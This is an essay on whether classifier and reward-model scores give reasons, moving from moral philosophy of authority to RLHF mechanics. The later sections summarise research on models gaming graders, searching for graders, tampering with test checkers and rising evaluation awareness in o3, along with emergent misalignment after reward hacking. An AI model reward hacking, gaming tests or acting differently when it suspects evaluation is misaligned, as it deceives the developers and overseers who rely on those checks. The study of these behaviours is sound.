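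Kearns and Star's measure of a reason's strength is less convincing. Suppose one flag raises the probability that the reviewer ought to block a mild insult from 10% to 64%, and another does the same for a text that could get someone killed. On their account the two reasons are equally strong, but most people would say she has much more reason to block the second text. A rise in probability measures how sure she can be that she ought to block a text, but leaves out how much blocking it matters.

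### The cabbage book and other objections

In *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations*, Brunero argues from another of Broome's cabbage examples, in which a reliable book says that you ought to eat cabbage. The book's advice is evidence that you ought to, but your reasons seem to be the facts that explain the advice, such as cabbage being low in calories. If God had a complete list of the pros and cons, including the low calories, adding the book's recommendation would be redundant. It would also count the same thing twice, unless the recommendation added no weight of its own. The same is true of adding a flag to a complete list of what is wrong with answer A.

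Brunero admits that people use advice like this when they decide what to eat, which makes it tempting to call the advice a reason. He therefore looks for evidence that is no use to the person it is about. Suppose a leading historian writes that Abraham Lincoln had conclusive reason not to eat cabbage, but doesn't say what it was. The historian's statement is excellent evidence that Lincoln ought not to have eaten cabbage, so on Kearns and Star's account it is a reason for Lincoln not to have eaten it. They distinguish between the reasons there are and the reasons someone has, so they could say that Lincoln never had this one. But it would still be a reason for him, which is hard to believe.

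Brunero argues that the account confuses reasons with facts about reasons. If you have seven reasons to take a walk, the fact that there are seven isn't an eighth reason. On this view, the flag is evidence that there is a reason to block answer A. The reviewer can sensibly act on the flag, and it can be her motivating reason, but it isn't a normative reason. This is close to the first of Väyrynen's two readings.

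Brunero also discusses what Jonathan Dancy calls enablers, which are facts that allow something else to be a reason. If you promised to do something and then learn that you can, it becomes more likely that you ought to do it. Your reason is still the promise. Likewise, the reviewer might learn that the company's exemption for medical advice doesn't cover answer A, which makes it more likely that she ought to block the answer but isn't something wrong with the answer itself.

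A fact can also be a reason for an action while being evidence that you ought not to do it. In Brunero's example, you have to choose one of two films for a group of friends. Harold strongly prefers film B, and everyone else always hates the films he strongly prefers. His preference is a reason to choose B, because his enjoyment counts too, but it is good evidence that you ought to choose A. With only two options, it can't raise both the probability that you ought to choose A and the probability that you ought to choose B. Kearns and Star could say that it raises the probability for B if you leave out the evidence that the others always hate the films he strongly prefers. Brunero answers that leaving this out would also give you a strong reason to defend Harold's taste in films, which you don't have.

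These objections don't affect what the reviewer should do. She can act on the flag whoever is right, and both sides can agree that it adds no weight for someone who already knows everything that is wrong with the answer. They disagree about what happens when the classifier mistakenly flags a harmless answer. Kearns and Star's account implies that there was a reason to block it, while Brunero's implies that there only seemed to be one. Brunero's account is closer to what the company ought to tell the user afterwards, which is that it made a mistake, not that there had been a reason to block the answer.

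### Evidence and instructions

The company could also give the reviewer a rule to block anything that scores above 0.5. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give people reasons to act. A weather forecaster is a theoretical authority, and a referee is a practical one. The classifier is at most like the forecaster, but the company's rule is meant to work like a referee's decision.

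The best-known account of practical authority is by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that, on Raz's account, an order from a legitimate authority gives you two reasons at once. One is a reason to do what the order requires. The other is an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on opposing considerations, even good ones. Raz calls the combination a protected, or pre-emptive, reason. It takes the place of the other reasons, so you don't weigh it against them.

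Suppose the reviewer has a hunch that flagged medical answers are usually fine. If the flag is only evidence, she should weigh it against her hunch. If the company's rule has authority over her, she should block the answer regardless of her hunch.

Why should anyone let someone else's order replace their own good reasons? In Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, the answer is that authority is justified by a service it performs for the people who are subject to it. Kirby sets out three conditions:

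1. You would conform better to the reasons that already apply to you if you tried to follow the authority's directives than if you didn't. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. On the matter in question, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.
3. The directives come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to you.

### Can "block anything above 0.5" meet the conditions?

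The rule could meet the first condition for a reviewer who sees only scores. Suppose that missing a harmful text and blocking a harmless one are equally bad. If she lets all 1,000 texts through, she makes 100 mistakes. If she follows the rule, she blocks 45 harmless texts and misses 20 harmful ones, for a total of 65 mistakes. If she follows the rule but lets through one in five flagged texts on hunches that are no better than chance, she misses 16 more harmful texts and blocks 9 fewer harmless ones, for a total of 72. She makes fewer mistakes if she doesn't act on her hunches, which is the point of a pre-emptive reason.

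Whether the rule helps depends on who is following it. A colleague who can read the texts might catch 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly block only 3% of the rest. That is 37 mistakes, compared with 65 for the rule, so the colleague would do worse by following it. It also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If withholding a harmless answer is twice as bad as letting a harmful one through, the rule's mistakes have a weighted total of 110 (45 × 2 + 20), compared with 100 for letting everything through, so having no classifier would be better.

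The second condition is probably easy to meet. Raz's main concern here is autonomy, the value of shaping your own life through your own decisions, and a reviewer doesn't shape her life by deciding whether strangers see answer A. Appeals might be an exception, because a user who appeals is usually asking for a person to think about the case.

The third condition is about how the company chose 0.5. The rule may meet it if the company considered the consequences of withholding emergency advice and of telling someone planning an overdose the dose. If 0.5 was just the software's default, the rule fails the condition even if it works well, because nobody weighed those consequences.

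Kirby also discusses a possible fourth condition. Raz later wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since otherwise they would follow the right authorities only by luck. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work count against this condition. If it holds, the reviewer needs good grounds for believing the figures of 80% and 5%. A vendor's results on a public benchmark may not be good enough if her company's texts differ from those in the benchmark.

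### Where the authority comes from

Some philosophers think that Raz's conditions can't create authority even when they are met. Placani objects in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that meeting the first condition gives people only reasons to believe that following an authority is justified. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the fact that obeying someone would help you comply better with your reasons is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. Suppose a rival company has a more accurate classifier, and the reviewer would make fewer mistakes if she obeyed the company's instructions. That might be a good reason to take the company's advice, but it doesn't give the company the right to tell her what to do.

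It is more natural to say that her employer can instruct her because she agreed to work there. Raz gives consent only a small role. On Kirby's reading, consent can make up the difference when an authority falls just short of the main conditions, but it can't justify a bad one. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, disagree with both Raz and Darwall about where to start. They treat practical authority simply as normative authority over action instead of belief, which leaves open whether it requires a right to command.

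On any of these views, the score of 0.62 doesn't have authority over the reviewer. Raz, whom Owens quotes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, thought the fundamental point about authority is that it moves a decision from one person to another. Here the decision has moved from the reviewer to whoever chose the threshold of 0.5. If that person had chosen 0.7, the same score would have required the reviewer to let the answer through.

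The user who asked about paracetamol is also affected by the rule and has probably never heard of it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that whether a system should have power over people is a separate question from how fairly it uses that power, and comes first. According to a summary of the paper, they also think much existing work wrongly equates legitimacy with public acceptance or qualities such as accuracy and efficiency. They look instead to theories of what makes a state legitimate, including consent and democratic authorisation. A private chat assistant has much less power than a state, and the user can go elsewhere. But the argument would apply fully if a government used the same classifier to decide which health questions its website answers.

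The philosopher Seth Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that power over them is legitimate, so those who hold it must be able to explain their decisions and the computational tools they use. A company that keeps its threshold secret would have trouble meeting it.

### Deferring to a score on a moral question

Even if the reviewer has good evidence and a legitimate instruction, there may be something wrong with letting a number settle a moral question. Most people take a mechanic's word that their brakes are worn, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend says so. Sarah McGrath has argued that this difference is puzzling. If there are moral facts, and some people know them better than others, it isn't clear why you shouldn't defer to those people as you would to a mechanic.

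Alison Hills answers that morality requires understanding as well as true beliefs. You should be able to see why an action is wrong, explain it and apply the same thinking to new cases, and you can't get that ability by taking someone's word. David Enoch defends deference, arguing that it can be the best way to avoid wronging people. If a friend is more reliable than you are about whether an action would harm someone unjustly, it seems self-indulgent to insist on your own judgement and put other people at greater risk.

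The reviewer who can't see answer A lacks ordinary facts, such as whether the answer states a dose. Nobody objects to deferring about those, so her case isn't really an example of what worries Hills and McGrath. Also, much of what she needs to know is whether the answer breaks a written rule, which can be more a clerical question than a moral one.

A better example is a colleague who has read the answer and knows who might misuse it, but still can't decide whether withholding it would be worse than releasing it, and so goes by the score. If the user asked why the company had blocked the answer, the colleague could only cite the score. Enoch's defence doesn't help much either, because it requires the classifier to be more reliable than the colleague about the moral question. An error rate measured against labels shows how well the classifier applies the content rules, but the colleague needs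 to know whether applying them here would be right.

Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine can't be held to account for whether its output is true, so its "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for a flag with known error rates. A smoke alarm can justify leaving a building even if nobody vouches for it, because alarms and fires tend to occur together. The argument is more persuasive for a moral verdict, where there is no similar record to check and you may have to rely on someone being willing to defend it.

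Many people seem to care who gives them advice. *Medical Economics* describes research led by the University of Kent in which people facing ethical dilemmas preferred human advisers to AI ones, even when the advice was identical. The article mentions concerns that AI systems lack human experience and genuine understanding. But the study covered moral advice to members of the public. A reviewer with hundreds of flags to review in a day has much less time to be sceptical, and might well rely on the score too much.

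## How a score acts on a model trained with it

While a language model writes an answer during training, its input is the prompt and the words it has written so far. The reward model scores the answer afterwards, and a training program uses that score to change the language model's weights. The language model never receives the score as input, unlike the reviewer in the last example, who reads a score of 0.62 and decides what to do about it.

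### The update

The usual way to do this is a policy-gradient method, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a version called GRPO. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program turns each score r_i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

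Leaving out an adjustment for length and two terms that keep the model from changing too much, the change in the weights θ is:

Δθ = η × average of [A_i × ∇ ln π(y_i|x)]

Here π(y_i|x) is the probability that the model gives response y_i to prompt x. The gradient ∇ ln π(y_i|x) is the direction of weight change that makes that response more probable, and η sets the step size. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

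Suppose the assistant writes four new answers to the paracetamol question:

| Answer | Correct dose | Flattering opening | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1.41 |

The average score is 1 and the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71, so answer 1's advantage is (2 − 1)/0.71 = 1.41. Adding 10 to every score also adds 10 to the average, so the advantages stay the same. The arbitrary offset in the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons therefore doesn't affect the update here.

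GRPO also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 would produce the same four advantages, so a trivial difference can move the weights as far as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias for questions with right and wrong answers. Each right answer has an advantage of 1 if two of four answers are right, but 1.73 if it is the only right one. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong therefore produce larger advantages.

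### Accuracy and flattery together

The reward model may have given answer 1 one point for its dose and one for its flattery, but the update uses only the total. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a response, so both the dose and the compliment become more probable. Answers 2 and 3 have no effect on the update, and answers 1 and 4 differ in both dose and flattery, so the update can't separate the two.

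Comparing more answers can separate the effect of rewarding a correct dose from the effect of rewarding flattery. Suppose a different reward model gives 2 points for a correct dose and nothing for flattery. The scores are then 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The update makes the compliment in answer 1 more probable and the one in answer 3 less probable, so the effects on flattery roughly cancel. They cancel only because the assistant also wrote a flattering answer with the wrong dose. If it flattered users only when it had the dose right, the update would reinforce both flattery and correct doses.

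*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised form of training, which maximises the score with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means stronger training. If the four answers start at 25% each and β is 1, answer 1 rises to 53% and answer 4 falls to 7%. The share of answers with a correct dose rises from 50% to 73%, and so does the share that flatter the user.

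In this setting, a trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the original model's responses. When training is weak, this condition means that responses with the trait score higher on average than those without it. As training gets stronger, a few responses with very high scores can matter more than the average.

To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N responses produced more agreement as N grew, and on the other prompts it produced less. The percentage might differ for responses written without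 such instructions, but the test is still good evidence that the difference in average score predicts whether agreement will rise or fall.

### A cause, not a consideration

The score of 2 is neither a normative nor a motivating reason for the assistant to state the dose. Training on the score makes the assistant more likely to state the dose next time, but the score isn't in the assistant's input, so the assistant doesn't take it into account. Similarly, a breeder who mates only the calmest dogs will end up with calmer dogs, even though the dogs don't know how the breeder rated them.

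The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a similar argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He claims that reward strengthens whatever processing inside the model led to it, rather than describing how good an outcome is. He also claims that trained systems probably won't come to want reward above all else, meaning that they won't reliably choose to get reward without doing the task if the alternative is doing the task without reward.

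In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the person presses the button, the processing at work in the robot is about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens that processing. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But training hasn't strengthened any tendency to pursue the button, so knowing about it gives the robot no motive to press it.

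Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as for seeking reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training should produce systems that seek reward, because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. Similarly, evolution selected for having descendants, but people don't care mainly about having as many as possible.

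The reply shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but not how likely it is. Turner accepts that if a system already makes decisions by thinking about reward, training will strengthen that thinking. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods of the kind described above, and says he hasn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He also suggests that training on many tasks could favour thoughts about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common.

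Those qualifications matter for current systems, which start from pretrained language models and train on many kinds of task. Their pretraining data also includes text about graders and reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examined part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Over that part of training, the model's written reasoning during alignment tests went from mentioning that it might be in such a test in 2% of cases to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about what would earn reward and more often searched its files for a grader. In many of these tests, it took misaligned actions about as often as before or more often, and this kind of reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

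A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in favour of the grader would be 40 percentage points.

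This gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 in the same kind of training. When the documents set the user against the developer, or either of them against a made-up EU law, the gaps stayed fairly flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A check on the method compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy.

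This is strong evidence against assuming that language models trained this way will be indifferent to reward. It doesn't refute everything Turner says, because Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Reading the model's reasoning may not show which kind of model it is. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning so full of guesses about what others want the model to think that it "permits nearly any interpretation".

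The experiment also separates the effect of a score from the effect of beliefs about it, because the documents described graders that don't exist and the models changed their programs without seeing a score. A belief such as "the grader rewards comprehensions" can work like a motivating reason, because the model can use it when choosing what to write. The scores from earlier training only helped to make the model responsive to such beliefs.

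### Accurate scores that teach slowly

When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. In training, the gaps between scores can matter too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow if the scores vary too little across the responses a model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of those scores at the start of training, averaged over prompts.

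If the four answers scored 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 0, their order would be the same, but the variance would fall from 0.5 to 0.005 and the minimum time would be about 4.6 times as long. A developer could restore the original variance by multiplying every score by 10, so Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on the same scale. Low variance then means a reward model uses little of its range to separate the responses that this particular language model tends to write.

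Researchers tested how a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect training, using a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's own scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version ranked every pair correctly, while one of the imperfect models ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly. The variance of the scores was 0.111 for the squeezed version and 0.630 for that imperfect model. Training with the squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with an imperfect model raised the true reward more than training with ArmoRM's unaltered scores.

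Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one round. Accuracy correlated at −0.40, but that figure depends heavily on the squeezed version, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, this didn't lead to a higher true reward.

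The training method probably matters too. These experiments mainly used RLOO, which subtracts an average from each score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which enlarges small gaps between scores, so squeezing the scores should slow training less with GRPO. The division would also enlarge any small errors in the scores.

### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

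The inaccurate reward models in that study did better early on, but with enough training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured this pattern, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model's responses for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

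The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When the researchers picked the response with the highest proxy score out of n, the gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the chosen responses differ from what the original model would typically write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For this method the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score is 0.67 when n is 4, peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results at n = 60,000. For policy-gradient training, βd becomes β ln d.

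Random error in the proxy can explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. As the proxy's score rose, the gold score would rise half as fast on average, but it would never fall. A fall requires another cause, such as the proxy rewarding a feature like length that accompanies quality in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones.

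Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' policy-gradient formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

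Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain from optimisation grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 25%, and a developer should raise K in step with log M. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but they tested methods that select or reweight responses, not policy-gradient training. They also used a large reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did, so neither study directly measures how human judgements of quality change.

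### Rewarded cheating

Models trained on programming tasks often get their scores from automatic tests, and some learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on real training tasks. The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

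The researchers call this method inoculation prompting. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI ran some of the study's tests on the o3 model described above and found no misaligned behaviour. But that model had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so this doesn't contradict the Anthropic result.

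Smaller experiments give more detail about the role of the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the solution. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when a line in the training prompt invited cheating, and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, used imitation instead of scores. The researchers added an instruction to cheat, then trained a model on programs that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model performed better after this training than before it. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

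In one sense, the instruction supplies the reason that the score lacks. If a user asks for a program that does nothing except pass the tests, the request is a reason to write one. Without the request, the same program would mislead the user but receive the same score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as changing the prompts to "explicitly justify the undesired behavior".

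But a model could respond to the instruction without treating it as a justification. The update raises π(y|x), the probability of a response given a prompt, and the instruction is part of x. Training may therefore tie cheating to that wording, so that the model rarely cheats without it. Africa and Holmes found evidence of such a tie after training models on reckless advice about extreme sports. In one version of the method, they labelled the reckless examples with an English instruction and mixed in some safe ones. When they added the instruction to prompts after training, one model gave misaligned answers to 32% of unrelated questions. When the label was instead a new token that users can't type, adding the English instruction produced misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

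The poor results with unrelated instructions suggest that the meaning of the prompt matters. However, Africa and Holmes cite work by Dubiński and others in which sentences that resembled the training instruction set off the misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. A model that cheated only because it had been asked to wouldn't start cheating when told not to. Africa and Holmes also cite findings that part of the effect comes from having any fixed prompt during training, and that the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

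The instruction gives people a reason to regard the cheating as acceptable. It also clearly changes what the model learns, but probably not because the model recognises that reason. A simpler explanation is that, with the instruction, the model gets a high score for cheating as requested rather than for cheating against the user's wishes. The update strengthens whichever combination is present, just as it strengthened the correct dose together with the compliment.

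## Whether explanations of a score give its reasons

If a company blocks answer A because it scored 0.62, someone may ask why it got that score. They may mean what caused the classifier to output 0.62, what would justify treating the answer as harmful, or what the classifier took as its reason.

Even when a person makes a decision, its causes, her motivating reason and its justification can all be different. Suppose a moderator blocks answer A because she thinks it gives no emergency advice, but she was tired and missed the advice in the last paragraph. Her tiredness helped cause the decision, and her motivating reason was the supposed lack of advice. A justification would have to be true of the answer, such as that it states a dose someone could use to plan an overdose.

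A classifier's score has causes. There may also be good reasons to block the answer, whether or not they affected the score. It is much less clear that a classifier has motivating reasons.

### What each kind of explanation answers

With invented figures, the usual kinds of explanation for answer A's harm score might look like this:

| Explanation | Example | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The number of grams contributed 0.30 to the score | Cause |
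| Contrastive example | Without the number of grams, the score would be 0.21 | Cause |
| Scores on separate criteria | Answers the question: 5 out of 5. Protects vulnerable readers: 2 out of 5 | Part of a justification, and the last step of the cause |
| Written critique | "The answer gives a dangerous dose to an unknown reader" | A justification, if it is true and relevant |

Attributions and contrastive examples describe what made a difference to the score, whether or not it should have. If a stray username had raised the score, the same methods would detect that too, but a username doesn't justify a higher score. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that even "cause" is the wrong word, because a machine-learning model is a mathematical object and explanations of its outputs are mathematical. That may be right about the function, but the classifier also runs on a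 physical computer, where deleting the number of grams changes the output. Neither a causal nor a mathematical explanation of the score settles whether the company should block the answer.

Separate criteria and critiques look more like justifications because they mention things that people recognise as reasons. Someone still has to check whether those things are true of answer A, and whether they affected the score.

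### Scores built from stated criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a response. In the Open Rubric System, or OpenRS, which Jia and colleagues designed, a language model compares two responses on each criterion. It gives a mark v from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better), and ordinary code then combines the marks using weights w:

s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

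A comparison of answer A with answer B, the refusal, could go like this:

| Criterion | Mark for A against B | Weight | Mark × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the user's question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Explains how to get emergency help | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids details that could help someone plan an overdose | −2 | 4 | −8 |

The total is −2 and the weights add up to 8, so the score is −0.25 and the refusal wins. If the weight on the last criterion were 2 instead of 4, the score would be 2/6, or about 0.33, and answer A would win. The answers tie when that weight is 3.

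People could therefore agree on every mark and still disagree about which answer is better. The weights determine how much a risk to a few readers matters compared with a benefit to the rest, which is the hardest moral judgement in the example. The table lists the weight as 4 but gives no reason for that value.

In OpenRS, the language model sets the weights for each pair of responses using a written guideline on which criteria to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable. Anyone can read and edit this guideline, which is an advantage over a reward model with a linear head. But Jia and colleagues used an automated search to refine its general part, keeping the edits that produced the highest agreement with human preferences on about 2,000 comparisons. Some of its principles may be there because they predict what annotators choose, rather than because anyone argued for them.

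Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learn the weights directly from preference data. Their system keeps a bank of criteria and scores a pair of responses a and b to a prompt x like this:

F(x, a, b) = α₁(x)w₁z₁ + α₂(x)w₂z₂ + …

Each z is a language model's mark on one criterion. It is 1 if only response a passes, −1 if only response b passes and 0 otherwise, plus 0.25 if a is better on that criterion or minus 0.25 if b is. Each w is a fixed weight, and each α depends on the words in the prompt. The system uses only the six criteria with the largest values of α × w. If the criterion about overdoses isn't among the six for the paracetamol question, the risk doesn't affect the score, and a user who reads the six marks might never notice.

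Training fits the weights to best reproduce which responses annotators preferred, so a large weight shows that a criterion helps predict their choices, but not that the criterion is important.

The method predicts choices well. On RubricBench, a test of response pairs that are hard to tell apart, the same judging model picked the better response 59.0% of the time with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned rubrics, and 83.1% with rubrics people wrote for each prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues think the model's own rubrics do badly because they describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity, instead of identifying what separates two similar answers. On safety questions, the human rubrics still did much better than the learned ones, with 92.5% against 83.8%.

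Criteria can also overlap. A rubric with separate entries for "accurate" and "factually correct" would count the correct dose in answer A twice, much like adding "and it is good" to a list of the answer's merits. *Support Vector Rubrics* penalizes selecting similar criteria together during training, which should reduce this double counting.

OpenRS writes its criteria after comparing the two responses, so they fit the actual differences, but a judging model that already leans towards one response could pick criteria that favour it. *Support Vector Rubrics* instead sets the criteria from the prompt alone. In both systems, a language model still assigns each mark. Even if a reader accepts the weights, the rubric does not explain why answer A got −2 for the risk of overdose.

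### Right verdicts with poor critiques

A generative reward model could at least explain its judgment, because it writes out its reasoning. Given a prompt and two responses, it writes a critique of each and then names the better one. Developers often train these models by rewarding only the final choice, so a correct choice earns the same reward even if the critique is poor.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, compared each model's critique with the human explanation, and a critique that matched too little counted as flawed.

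When RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small generative reward model, made the correct choice, its critique was flawed 44.24% of the time. The rate was 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. In one of the paper's examples, a model picked the better of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the winner was better structured. According to the human critique, the losing answer contained historical errors.

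The mismatch was very rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. With only two options, a guess is right half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on about 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If all its mistakes were wrong guesses, it would have made about as many right guesses, so 18 of every 82 correct choices, or 22%, would be guesses. This is close to the measured 26%. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 24%, well below the measured 34%, so guessing probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch.

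These percentages depend on a language model's judgement, and one of the models judged its own critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques that they had labelled. Gemini's judgements matched 92% of the labels when it compared a critique's main points with those of a human critique, but 73% when it judged a critique without a human one. With 49 cases, the true rate for the first method could easily be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Errors by the judge could therefore explain a good part of Gemini's 26%, though hardly all of the 44%.

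The human critique is also an imperfect standard. A person might favor answer A for its emergency advice, while a model's critique favors it for its correct dose. Both reasons are good, but the model's critique could count as flawed because it differs from the human one. The paper also reports that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. This is less informative than it seems, since an argument for one response will rarely match a human argument for the other.

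Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a finer measure on the same dataset. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate reasons, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons. Each of 19 language models then gave its five most important reasons and a choice. Another language model matched these reasons to the human ones, using each reason at most once. The measure, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that a model's list covers.

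OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements under 100 characters, and both models picked the right response. o3's rationale pointed out that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini's cited the chosen response's emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters" as strengths. o3 matched three of the four human reasons, and o3-mini matched none.

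Even the best models covered only about 40% of the human reasons, partly because a model limited to five reasons can't match all seven of a person's. A different judging model gave almost identical results, so the findings don't depend on one judge. However, two language models could agree with each other and still match reasons differently from people.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls the mismatch "deceptive alignment", a term that normally describes a model that behaves well to hide its aims. Hidden aims are not needed to explain the mismatch, because training a model only on its choices does not reward it for giving good reasons for them.

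### Training on the reasons too

The obvious remedy is to reward good critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a generative reward model 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if the choice was correct and the critique matched the human one well enough. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of the model's points that match human points and the share of human points that the model covers. If a person made two main points and the model made three, one match gives an F1 of 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus, while two matches give 0.8.

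Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for comparisons that lacked one. A reward model with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a version without the bonus. The researchers then used this kind of reward model to train a language model. Four other language models compared its answers with those of a model trained on choices alone, and its answers won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%.

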